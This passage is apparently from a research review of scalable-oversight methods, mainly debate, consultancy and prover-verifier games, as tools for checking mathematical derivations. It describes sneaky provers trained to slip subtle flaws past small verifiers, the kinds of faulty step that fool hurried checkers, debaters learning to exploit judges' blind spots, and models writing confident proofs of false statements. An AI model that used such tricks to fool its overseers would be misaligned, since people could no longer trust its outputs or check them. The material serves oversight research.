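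In that idealized case, debate's advantage would grow with depth. The PrOntoQA transcripts give reason to doubt the 90% figure, because the judge repeatedly misjudged flaws that a debater had pointed out. If a judge can't assess the named inference, accuracy under debate would still be flat across depths, but much lower. Even a strong debater may fail to find the flaw in a long derivation, and then accuracy under debate would also fall with depth.

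It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Kenton and colleagues do not split their PrOntoQA results by number of hops. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) bases its debate setup on theirs but varies debater and judge strength instead of problem depth. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) varies difficulty, using 1,800 knights, knaves and spies puzzles with four to nine players. But its agents discuss one player at a time and revise their own answers, so it tests debate as a way for a group to solve problems.

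The recent generators also have other purposes. Juran and colleagues use theirs to test and train solvers. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes one for training models by reinforcement learning, with separate settings for the depth of the proof and the number of plausible conclusions to choose from. The second setting would suit debate well, since each problem comes with wrong answers for a debater to defend. The experimenter would still have to produce derivations for those answers, either by corrupting a proof or by having a model write them.

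## How a wrong derivation gets past a checker

A hurried checker tends to read a derivation from top to bottom, checking whether each line follows from the one before. This can miss a faulty line that looks like the lines around it, or the absence of a line that the derivation needs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept, and these solutions include good examples of the first kind of flaw.

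### Five flaws and the checks that expose them

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, includes a problem about ages. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. The trained model wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first applies the father's "five times" to Shawna. This is a misread condition, like the $20 fall in the price problem. A checker can expose it by tracing each number back to its source in the problem's wording.

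Another of the model's solutions contains an arithmetic slip. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost equally. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The model divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25, rounded up to 4 on the grounds that nobody can buy part of a gallon, and charged each flatmate $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate pays $75. The slip is easy to miss because it comes in the middle of a long sentence that correctly explains the need to round up. A checker can catch it by multiplying back, since three gallons cover 1,200 square feet.

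A missing case is harder to spot than an error within a single line. Suppose the question is which whole numbers x make (x² − 5x + 5) raised to the power (x² − 9x + 20) equal to 1. A derivation might cover the case where the exponent is 0, which gives x = 4 and x = 5, and the case where the base is 1, which gives x = 1 and x = 4, and end with three solutions. Each equation is solved correctly, but −1 raised to an even power is also 1, which adds x = 2 and x = 3. Checking the lines one at a time will not reveal the omission. The checker has to ask why the list of cases is complete, or try a value that the list leaves out.

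The other two flaws depend on a claim that sounds familiar. A solver asked for the smallest positive whole number whose square is divisible by 12 may argue that if 12 divides a², then 12 divides a, and answer 12. The right answer is 6, because 6² = 36. The claim looks safe because it is true when 12 is replaced by 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 or 10. The derivation uses it only once, but trying small numbers shows that it is false.

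An unproved extremal step asserts that some arrangement gives the largest or smallest possible value. If x and y are non-negative and add up to 10, a solver may say that x² + y² is largest "by symmetry" when both are 5, giving 50. A checker who tried the extremes would find that x = 10 and y = 0 give 100. The same argument gives the right answer for the largest product xy, though it proves nothing there either. Checking the final answer against an answer key would therefore expose the faulty step in the first problem but not in the second.

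Faulty claims seem to matter more than slips once the mathematics is hard. In *IMProofBench* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, the people who wrote the research-level questions classified the errors in models' answers. Logical errors, especially unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common and occurred in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. Every other kind of error stayed well below 20%.

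A checker who looks hard for missing cases can also flag cases that the proof doesn't need. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct, but the judge had faulted them for omitting a case about cubes that a longer human proof included and the statement did not require.

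### Training one model to mislead another

The solutions about ages and paint came from a prover-verifier game, in which a prover model writes solutions and a much smaller verifier model scores them. Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the initial training of their main verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power that the prover's did. The problems came from GSM8K and a set of 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. Each model trained on half of the training problems.

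Kirchner and colleagues aim for a prover whose solutions are checkable, which they define by two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the team measured how close the trained models came.

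In each round of training, the verifier first learns from the answer key to score right solutions above wrong ones. The prover then trains in one of two roles, assigned at random in its prompt. Both roles earn a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be right and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. The sneaky prover is also prompted to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is likely to fail later. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the data carry over.

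The verifier became harder to fool. To test this, the team trained new provers solely to attack verifiers of different sizes. After the first round, none of these provers could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack worked on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions also became more local. When GPT-4 scored small portions of the wrong solutions for soundness, the average score rose in later rounds, while the lowest score remained very low. This suggests that the solutions were mostly sound with one bad step, though the improvement was uneven. A third-round solution about firewood claims that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14.

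The verifier's size affected training, which is relevant to choosing a judge for debate. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with repetitive talk about notation. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions and did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings.

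### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small verifier finds easy to check are also easy for people. In the main study, 75 paid checkers had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false. They could not use scratch paper or a calculator and got no feedback on their judgments. Each checker saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours. The team excluded four checkers who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

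An earlier pilot used 10 checkers with a one-minute limit. It produced the results for the sneaky prover and for a third kind of training, which rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score.

| What the training rewarded | The model's own accuracy | How people did when checking its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Rose the most | Nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions, and slower |
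| Right and convincing (helpful prover) | Rose by about half as much | More accurate and faster with each round, ending level with the starting model's solutions |
| Wrong and convincing (sneaky prover) | Fell, as intended | Fairly accurate at first, then less accurate in later rounds (pilot) |
| Convincing only | Fell once the prover learned to exploit the verifier | No significant change (pilot) |

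The "nearly twice" figure comes from OpenAI and compares errors, not accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues chart the human accuracies, but in the text they say only whether accuracy rose or fell.

The sneaky prover result is the most relevant to debate but has the weakest evidence. It comes from the pilot, where checkers saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness alone could explain why they did worse on the later solutions. Practice would have had the opposite effect and could have hidden a larger decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" for this reason. The results for the helpful prover and for training on right answers are more reliable because they come from the main study, which assigned solutions at random.

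The time limit also restricts what we can conclude from the results. Given ten minutes, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves, and the style of the solution would hardly matter. With 45 seconds and no paper, they depend on the text, much as a judge does when a problem is too hard for it. A checker can also give the right true-or-false verdict without finding the flaw, a gap that Recchia and colleagues later measured in models using their annotated errors.

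### What legibility costs

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions harder to check. In the 2024 experiment, the prover began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, which presumably gave it more chances to get the answer right. Later in training, its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People's accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

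The game prevented this but sacrificed some accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. OpenAI reported that the helpful prover improved half as much as it did when trained on answers alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training on answers alone. Together, these figures imply that the model started at about 40%.

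Part of the legibility tax may come from the design. The prover reasoned in the same text it submitted as its solution, so any pressure to write clearly also limited how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to explain it, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. The translator lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing.

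On 1,024 grade-school test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. That is a much larger loss of accuracy than in 2024, and they acknowledge that it may be partly because this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The models were small and old. The solver and translator were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. The translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but no people checked them, so it is unknown whether they are easier for a person to judge.

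Both versions of the game need an answer key during training. Kirchner and colleagues left for later work the question that matters for oversight, which is whether a model trained this way also writes checkable solutions to problems without a key.

### Experts and models grading whole proofs

Even experts with plenty of time make mistakes. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six models to 1,010 competition problems. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw a reference solution where one existed, justified each verdict in writing and could abstain. They accepted 43% of the proofs.

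Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all of them arose this way, each judge accepted roughly 9% of the wrong proofs. The real rate could be higher, because judges who overlook the same flaw agree, and the calculation counts both as right.

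After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team began showing them summaries in which OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. This resembles a critic assisting a judge. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, though their reports are the only evidence of better accuracy. The team found no sign that the summaries biased the judges' verdicts towards the model's own.

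The corpus also shows how often a right answer comes with an invalid derivation. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%. In a debate experiment that uses only an answer key, a judge who rightly rejects an invalid derivation of a right answer is marked wrong.

On *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, about as often as a second expert's did. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 88.1% after training on the corpus. Since the labels contain errors, even a perfect judge would match only about 95% of them. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), which reviews the results, models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in those of other models, so a judge from the same family as the solver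 may miss more errors.

Cheaper judges can do well if they have something to compare the proof with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive open models a candidate proof, a correct proof and a marking scheme, and compared their verdicts with human ones on 1,000 cases. By majority vote, the models passed 91.2% of the proofs that human graders had passed. When all three had to agree, 85.5% of the proofs they passed had also passed human grading, the highest share for any voting rule, but about one in seven had failed it. A judge in a debate has neither the correct proof nor the marking scheme, so it could well accept wrong proofs more often.

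A single model's overall verdict on a solution can be unreliable. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions to inequality problems. Five judges with narrower tasks reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the same kind of solutions.

Research-level proofs may have no complete human grading. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) identifies no confirmed error of substance remaining in the main results of ten advances that OpenAI published. It acknowledges that gaps may remain, and it does not claim that people have reconstructed every informal proof.

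### Proofs of statements that are false

A model can also go wrong before starting the proof, by accepting a false statement as something to prove. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and used GPT-5-mini to turn each one into a false but plausible statement. A former olympiad medallist refined these statements and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to spot, leaving 504.

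The altered problems require proofs of plausible but false statements. In one, the original task was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered task is to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. In another, the original task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered task is to prove that all its roots are real. A third altered task is to prove that a nonzero function with a given property exists, when only the zero function has it.

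The team then asked ten models to prove the false statements and counted the responses that attempted a proof without identifying the problem. A panel of three GPT-5-mini calls labeled the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

| Model | Tried to prove the false statement, all problems | Proof problems whose true version it solved | Proof problems whose true version it did not solve |
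|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |

Of the ten models, GPT-5 attempted false proofs least often and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, at 70.2%. These models are about a year old, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern across problems is still informative. GPT-5 attempted a false proof in 38.9% of the problems that call for a proof, which implies about 12% for those with a final answer. It was also much more likely to attempt one when it could not solve the true version of the problem.

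Petrov and colleagues conclude that all models are substantially more likely to try to prove a false statement when the problem is harder. The table supports this for GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast but hardly for gpt-oss-120B, whose two rates are almost the same. A small model judged which of the original problems had been solved, and its mistakes would blur any difference. Greater ability does not reliably prevent the error either, since DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.4% of the original problems, the third-best result, and still tried to prove most of the false ones.

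These rates measure how often a model writes a false proof, not how often a judge approves one. A request to prove a statement implies that it is true, whereas a judge is usually told that the solution may be wrong. GPT-5's good results as a grader suggest that this difference matters, although the two studies used different problems. The rates are more directly relevant to what debaters and consultants will write. An experimenter who assigns a wrong answer will often get a confident derivation of it, sometimes from a model that has not noticed the answer is wrong.

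### Whether people and models miss the same flaws

Using a small model in place of a human judge makes most sense if they make the same mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find some evidence that they do. Solutions that became easier for the small verifier to judge also became easier for people, and in the pilot, wrong solutions that fooled the verifier became harder for people to judge too. But training the prover only to convince made the verifier more robust without significantly changing human accuracy.

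GPT-5 and a second human expert matched the labels in *The Open Proof Corpus* about equally often, but they may have missed different flaws. If the model and the human labeller both overlooked a flaw, the model's verdict counts as correct, so the labels don't expose the error.

People also defer to a system they believe is usually right, a weakness that balanced experiments tend to hide. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers a series of 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers and time to research them online. The participants became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, an older model scored 75% alone, while people who could talk to it scored 69%. They would have scored higher by accepting all its answers,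 but then they would never have caught a mistake.

Neither experiment used mathematics, where a person can test a step without looking anything up. Deference may still be a problem there, since a checker who knows that the solver is right 95% of the time has little reason to spend 45 seconds looking for a dropped case.

Carro and colleagues compared people and models most directly, but their tasks involved no derivations. Judges chose between two factual statements, for example whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges given no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this change was not statistically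 significant.

Some of that contrast may arise because the people had more room to improve. Roughly half of them began with a false belief about the topic, while the models were already right about 85% of the time. The question was also factual, and a judge can't settle a factual question by checking whether one line follows from another. For derivations, a fairer comparison would ask people and models to mark the same wrong solutions and name the faulty step, with enough time to work through them.

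## Comparing debate, consultancy and the judge alone when answers are assigned

Kenton and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) made the first broad comparison of the protocols on problems that the judge can read in full. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with two candidate answers per question. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters. Four models served as judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds, and the consultant argued once for each answer to every question. The judges named an answer without writing out their reasoning. Newer models have long since surpassed all four judges, so the results are evidence about the judges of 2024, not about those an experimenter would choose today.

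### Results by judge

On five of the tasks, the judge sees everything the debaters see. These "closed" tasks are GSM8K, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (very hard science questions). Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all five. Whether debate beat the judge alone, with the five tasks pooled, depended on which judge was used.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with the judge alone | How Kenton and colleagues interpret it |
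|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower | The judge is probably too weak to learn much from the arguments |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) | Among the most relevant cases for oversight |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Among the most relevant cases for oversight |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower | The judge is as capable as the debaters, so there is no gap |

Only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate, and that result is fragile. Its p-value of 0.037 means that if debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 4% of the time. Testing four judges makes it more likely that at least one will show such a difference by chance. A common correction for this would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which the GPT-3.5 result does not meet.

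On this interpretation, debate helps a judge that can follow the arguments but could not have produced them. The results fit, but they rely on a single judge at each end of the range. Kenton and colleagues also suggest another explanation. Developers tune models to answer questions directly, because most benchmarks test that, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for the models. If so, some of the losses come from the format, and training the judges on debates might reverse them.

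The pooled figures cover 640 questions, of which only the 256 from GSM8K and PrOntoQA concern mathematics or formal logic. Kenton and colleagues chart these two tasks separately but give no accuracies or significance tests for them in the text, so the size of any gain or loss on mathematics alone is unknown. Little could be concluded from the chart anyway, because with 128 questions per task, an accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

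Debate also had two advantages over consultancy besides an opponent. Both protocols limited speeches to 150 words, so a debate could give the judge 900 words from the stronger model and a consultancy only 450. Khan and colleagues had equalized the totals. Each debater also wrote four versions of every speech and submitted the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro picked as most persuasive, a step that Kenton and colleagues describe only for debate. Neither advantage seems to have mattered much, since accuracy barely changed when Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols to one round or had the debaters submit their first attempt.

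### When the judge is as strong as the debaters

Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss repeats an earlier finding. Before settling on stories with hidden text, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 argue for two possible answers to questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and had GPT-4 judge the debates. Debate scored below GPT-4's best result without debate on every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

That comparison puts debate at a slight disadvantage, because the team used the best of four ways of prompting a single model. GPT-4 also scored above 70% on each of these question sets unaided, which limited how much debate could add. But on GPQA, a harder set where GPT-4 scored under 40%, Khan and colleagues observed anecdotally that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively.

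Khan and colleagues also tested a gap in ability between debaters and judge, with GPT-4 debating and Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic, judging. On MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with debate than alone. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues later concluded about Gemma 7B.

In these attempts, debaters assigned a wrong answer on MMLU or on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, often conceded or admitted the subtle errors they had put into their own solutions. On the price problem, for example, the debater for $80 might admit that the second 25% applies to $100. Such admissions are a bigger problem for mathematics than for stories, because a long story contains quotations that make several answers look plausible, but a wrong answer to an algebra problem has no valid proof.

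Each concession gives the judge an easy correct verdict. If debaters with wrong answers always conceded, the judge would score 100%, but the protocol would be useless once the debaters didn't know the right answer. Khan and colleagues could not prevent concessions by rewriting the prompts, and one small change to the consultant's prompt added concessions on a further 3% of all questions.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that training their models to be honest may also have weakened the dishonest side. If so, the accuracies they report for debate and consultancy are too high relative to the judge alone, where the judge hears no concessions. Debate's advantage on the closed tasks, already small or absent, would then be even weaker.

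### Why a consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to beat

A judge can score higher with debate than with consultancy even if it learns nothing from the debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge working alone is right 80% of the time. In consultancy, it adopts the consultant's answer in 40% of cases, regardless of the argument, and otherwise uses its own. The consultant is right half of the time, so the judge scores 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%. If the two arguments in a debate cancel out and the judge always uses its own answer, it scores 80%, which is 12 percentage points higher than in consultancy.

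In general, a judge that is right with probability a on its own and defers to the consultant with probability d loses d × (a − 0.5) in accuracy under consultancy. Judges who could not see the stories started at about 50%, so they lost almost no accuracy this way. A judge that can already solve most of the problems loses a lot. The even split therefore handicaps consultancy most on problems with no hidden text, which include all the mathematics.

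Like Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues used an even split between right and wrong answers to represent the worst case of training on human ratings. Raters who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would reward a convincing case for $80 as readily as one for $75, so the training would not steer the model towards either. Consultancy with an even split is therefore a fair baseline for testing whether debate improves on oversight that has already failed, but a poor estimate of how well consultancy would work with a model that is usually right.

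They acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline because of the 50/50 split. They would consider a significant improvement over the judge alone strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one on the closed tasks. Elasky and colleagues similarly argue that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. But such a consultant may also argue badly, which helps the judge when the assigned answer is wrong. These two effects work in opposite directions, and as far as these studies show, nobody has separated them on mathematics problems.

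The same design can still leave human judges no more accurate than chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known technologies, judges were right 51.3% of the time before a consultancy and 48.8% after it. Judges who read debates improved, but they had started with more false beliefs to correct.

### Replications on grade-school mathematics

Later in 2024, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa ran the comparison on GSM8K alone in *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*. They generated wrong answers with proofs for 100 questions. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took part in one-turn debates. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

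Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. This weak result is for mathematics alone, so it avoids the problem of pooled tasks, and it comes from mostly different models and another way of producing wrong answers. However, some debaters were weaker than their judge. A debate between copies of Llama 2 7B is unlikely to help GPT-4o much, and including such pairings could hide a benefit of debate in the other pairings.

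Some results also suggest that judges favour models like themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, while neither Llama judge did. This difference in ranking could also mean that Llama 2 7B was the worst debater and the GPT judges were better at noticing. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested, and they speculated that a judge prefers text from its own model family.

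Such a preference does little harm when two copies of one model debate each other, since it favours both sides equally. Consultancy has no second side to balance it, so a judge from the consultant's family could defer more often, whether or not the answer is right.

The same three researchers got a better result for debate the following year. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, again used 100 GSM8K questions, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The debaters were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate did better than every other protocol, including the judge alone. Consultancy did worse than the judge alone. A single argument with no questions from the judge did no better than the judge alone, so the team suspected that the conversation itself makes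 the judge easier to manipulate.

The protocols were scored by how much each one rewards an agent for telling the truth. Suppose the correct answer is $75, the wrong answer is $80, and an agent earns one point for each percentage point of probability the judge gives its answer. If the judge gives $75 a probability of 90% after a consultant defends it, and $80 a probability of 60% after a consultant defends that, the truthful consultant earns 30 points more. If the judge alone gives $75 a probability of 75%, an agent earns 75 points for the truth and 25 for the falsehood, a difference of 50. Consultancy in this example still rewards the truth, but less than the judge alone does.

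The score that Sudhir and colleagues use for consultancy differs less from judge accuracy than their criticism of accuracy suggests. They argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for consultancy and that the earlier comparisons with debate were therefore incorrect. Their published results use a variant of the score based on squared errors. Algebraically, this variant depends only on the judge's average probability for the right answer over equal numbers of right and wrong consultancies. In the example, that average is (90% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 65%, against 75% for the judge alone, so both measures put the protocols in the same order.

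The new measure does give a better reason for the even split. If the 50/50 average is treated as an accuracy, it assumes that consultants argue for wrong answers half of the time, which is hard to justify. If it is treated as a measure of incentives, it compares the rewards a consultant would get for arguing each answer and assumes nothing about which one it would choose. Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on consultants' actual choices with a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the agent chooses to argue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of GSM8K questions, so this protocol would score very well while providing no oversight.

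The measure doesn't explain why debate beat the judge alone in 2025 but not consistently in 2024, since for debate it is nearly the same as accuracy. The newer debaters, the calculators or the choice of judge could each be responsible. Calculators also create a small information gap, because a debater can report a product that the judge cannot easily check. The 2025 result is encouraging, but it comes from one judge and 100 questions and does not overturn the earlier results.

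### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Developers who train models to win debates will make them more persuasive, so it matters whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve. Researchers measure persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. In the version that Kenton and colleagues used, a debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

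1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/500)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 61% of the time. Each model gets one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate, the judge's expected accuracy depends on the difference between these ratings. If extra skill adds 200 points to both, the judge is no more accurate. On the price problem, a better debater may explain more clearly why the fall is $25, but it may also defend $20 better.

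When the judge could not see the text of the stories, Khan and colleagues found that judges of debates became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, because skill helped the truthful side more. Judges became less accurate in consultancy, because optimizing for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers. This is the best evidence that the two protocols respond differently to stronger models, but it comes from a task where the judge had less information than the debaters and consultants.

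The closed tasks showed no such clear trend. Kenton and colleagues found that every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer, which supports the basic premise of debate. But this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's overall rating, and judge accuracy varied little between debaters. Having a debater choose the best of four speeches raised its rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. This evidence is limited, since the 512 matches covered nine tasks and five debaters, or about 57 per task. Panickssery and colleagues also found no positive relationship on GSM8K, with more debaters and a single subject.

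Kenton and colleagues think the difference may arise because a judge depends less on the debaters when nothing is hidden from it. A judge that has already worked out the price will give the same verdict however good the arguments are, which would flatten the relationship even if better debaters did argue better.

In 2025, Sudhir and colleagues found a positive relationship on GSM8K between an agent's expected score and the reward for truth in debate, but none in consultancy. Part of the relationship in debate may come from how they define the expected score, which can give more weight to whichever answer earns the agent more. If two copies of one model debate and the judge favors the correct answer, both measures rise with the probability the judge gives that answer, so they would move together automatically.

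Persuasiveness also depends on who is judging. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The human judges were almost equally accurate with both, although model judges had rated the two 139 points apart. Tuning a debater to one judge may therefore fit it to that judge's preferences rather than make it argue well.

Experiments with 2026 models make that risk more concrete, although they do not assign answers. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), a proposer and a critic argued about programs, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Selecting the best of ten attempts raised the proposer's accuracy by 20% to 40%, but in some settings it also led the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the training experiment with the Gemini 2.5 models, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic had much more difficulty learning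 to persuade a judge to adopt the true solution than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. They expect training with debate to lead to exploitation by default unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

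## Comparing the protocols when the model defends its own answer

A deployed model argues for the answer it has reached, and nobody assigns it a wrong answer to defend on half of its problems. The danger is that the judge will accept the model's answer when it is wrong.

Consultancy with assigned answers is a poor guide to how well judges catch a model's own mistakes. Experimenters assign wrong answers on both easy and hard problems, whereas a model's own mistakes fall mostly on hard problems, which the judge is also likely to find hard. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as with assigned answers. When it argued for a wrong one, they were less accurate in open consultancy, which the team suspects was because the questions were harder. If so, assigned-answer consultancy overstates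 how well a judge would catch the mistakes a strong model makes.

### The case for trusting an open consultant

Fabien Roger proposed the format in *Open consultancy* (2024) as a way to train a model. The consultant picks a side and justifies it, the judge estimates the probability that this side is right, and the consultant receives that probability as its reward. After training, the judge is no longer needed, and the consultant's choice becomes the final answer. The method depends on the best case for the right answer being more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, so that a consultant that maximizes its reward will choose the right answer.

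Roger also argues that some mathematical statements can be settled only by a long calculation whose result is hard to predict. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half of the time the result will contradict that side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

The condition may well fail when the judge is weak at mathematics. A commenter on Roger's post pointed out that plausible arguments can be written both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one of them might accept it, whichever it is, but would have to compare them after reading both. On the price problem, a judge might accept $80 from a lone consultant even if they would reject it after seeing both derivations.

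### What the judges did in 2024

Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time on the five closed tasks. The consultant or protagonist was therefore wrong on about 100 of the 640 questions, spread over several subjects.

Kenton and colleagues found that, in open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, judges followed the protagonist less often. This made them slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. The team charts the accuracies for each judge but describes these differences in the text without numbers.

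On the closed tasks, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, so its overall accuracy was about the same in open debate and open consultancy. The weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. This is a problem for debate, because the weaker judges are the relevant ones for oversight.

The design accounts for some of this. Both open formats reuse the assigned-answer transcripts, so the judge's overall accuracy in open debate is essentially the same as with assigned answers. In open consultancy, however, the consultant is right 84% of the time, up from 50%. A judge inclined to agree with the consultant therefore becomes much more accurate without getting any better at checking answers.

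Roger was not surprised that judges did badly when the consultant was wrong. In a comment on the results, he described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. If the consultant's choice were scored as the final answer, as he intended, open consultancy would have been right 84% of the time. Kenton and colleagues replied that they score the judge's answer because they want to know what feedback the consultant would receive in training. The judge's answer seems the more useful measure when the model may be wrong. Roger's comment also led the team to look for bugs and correct the published results.

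### How the balance shifts as the model improves

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the judge approves 85% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones in open consultancy, but 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones in open debate.

| Model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy, open consultancy | Judge's accuracy, open debate | Wrong answers approved per 1,000 problems, open consultancy | Wrong answers approved per 1,000 problems, open debate |
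|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 68% | 320 | 200 |
| 84% | 75% | 75% | 128 | 80 |
| 96% | 82% | 79% | 32 | 20 |

Compared with consultancy, debate lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and raises it by 30 when the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, debate gives higher overall accuracy when 5p < 30(1 − p), or when p is below about 86%. Above that, consultancy gives higher overall accuracy, although the judge still approves more wrong answers than under debate.

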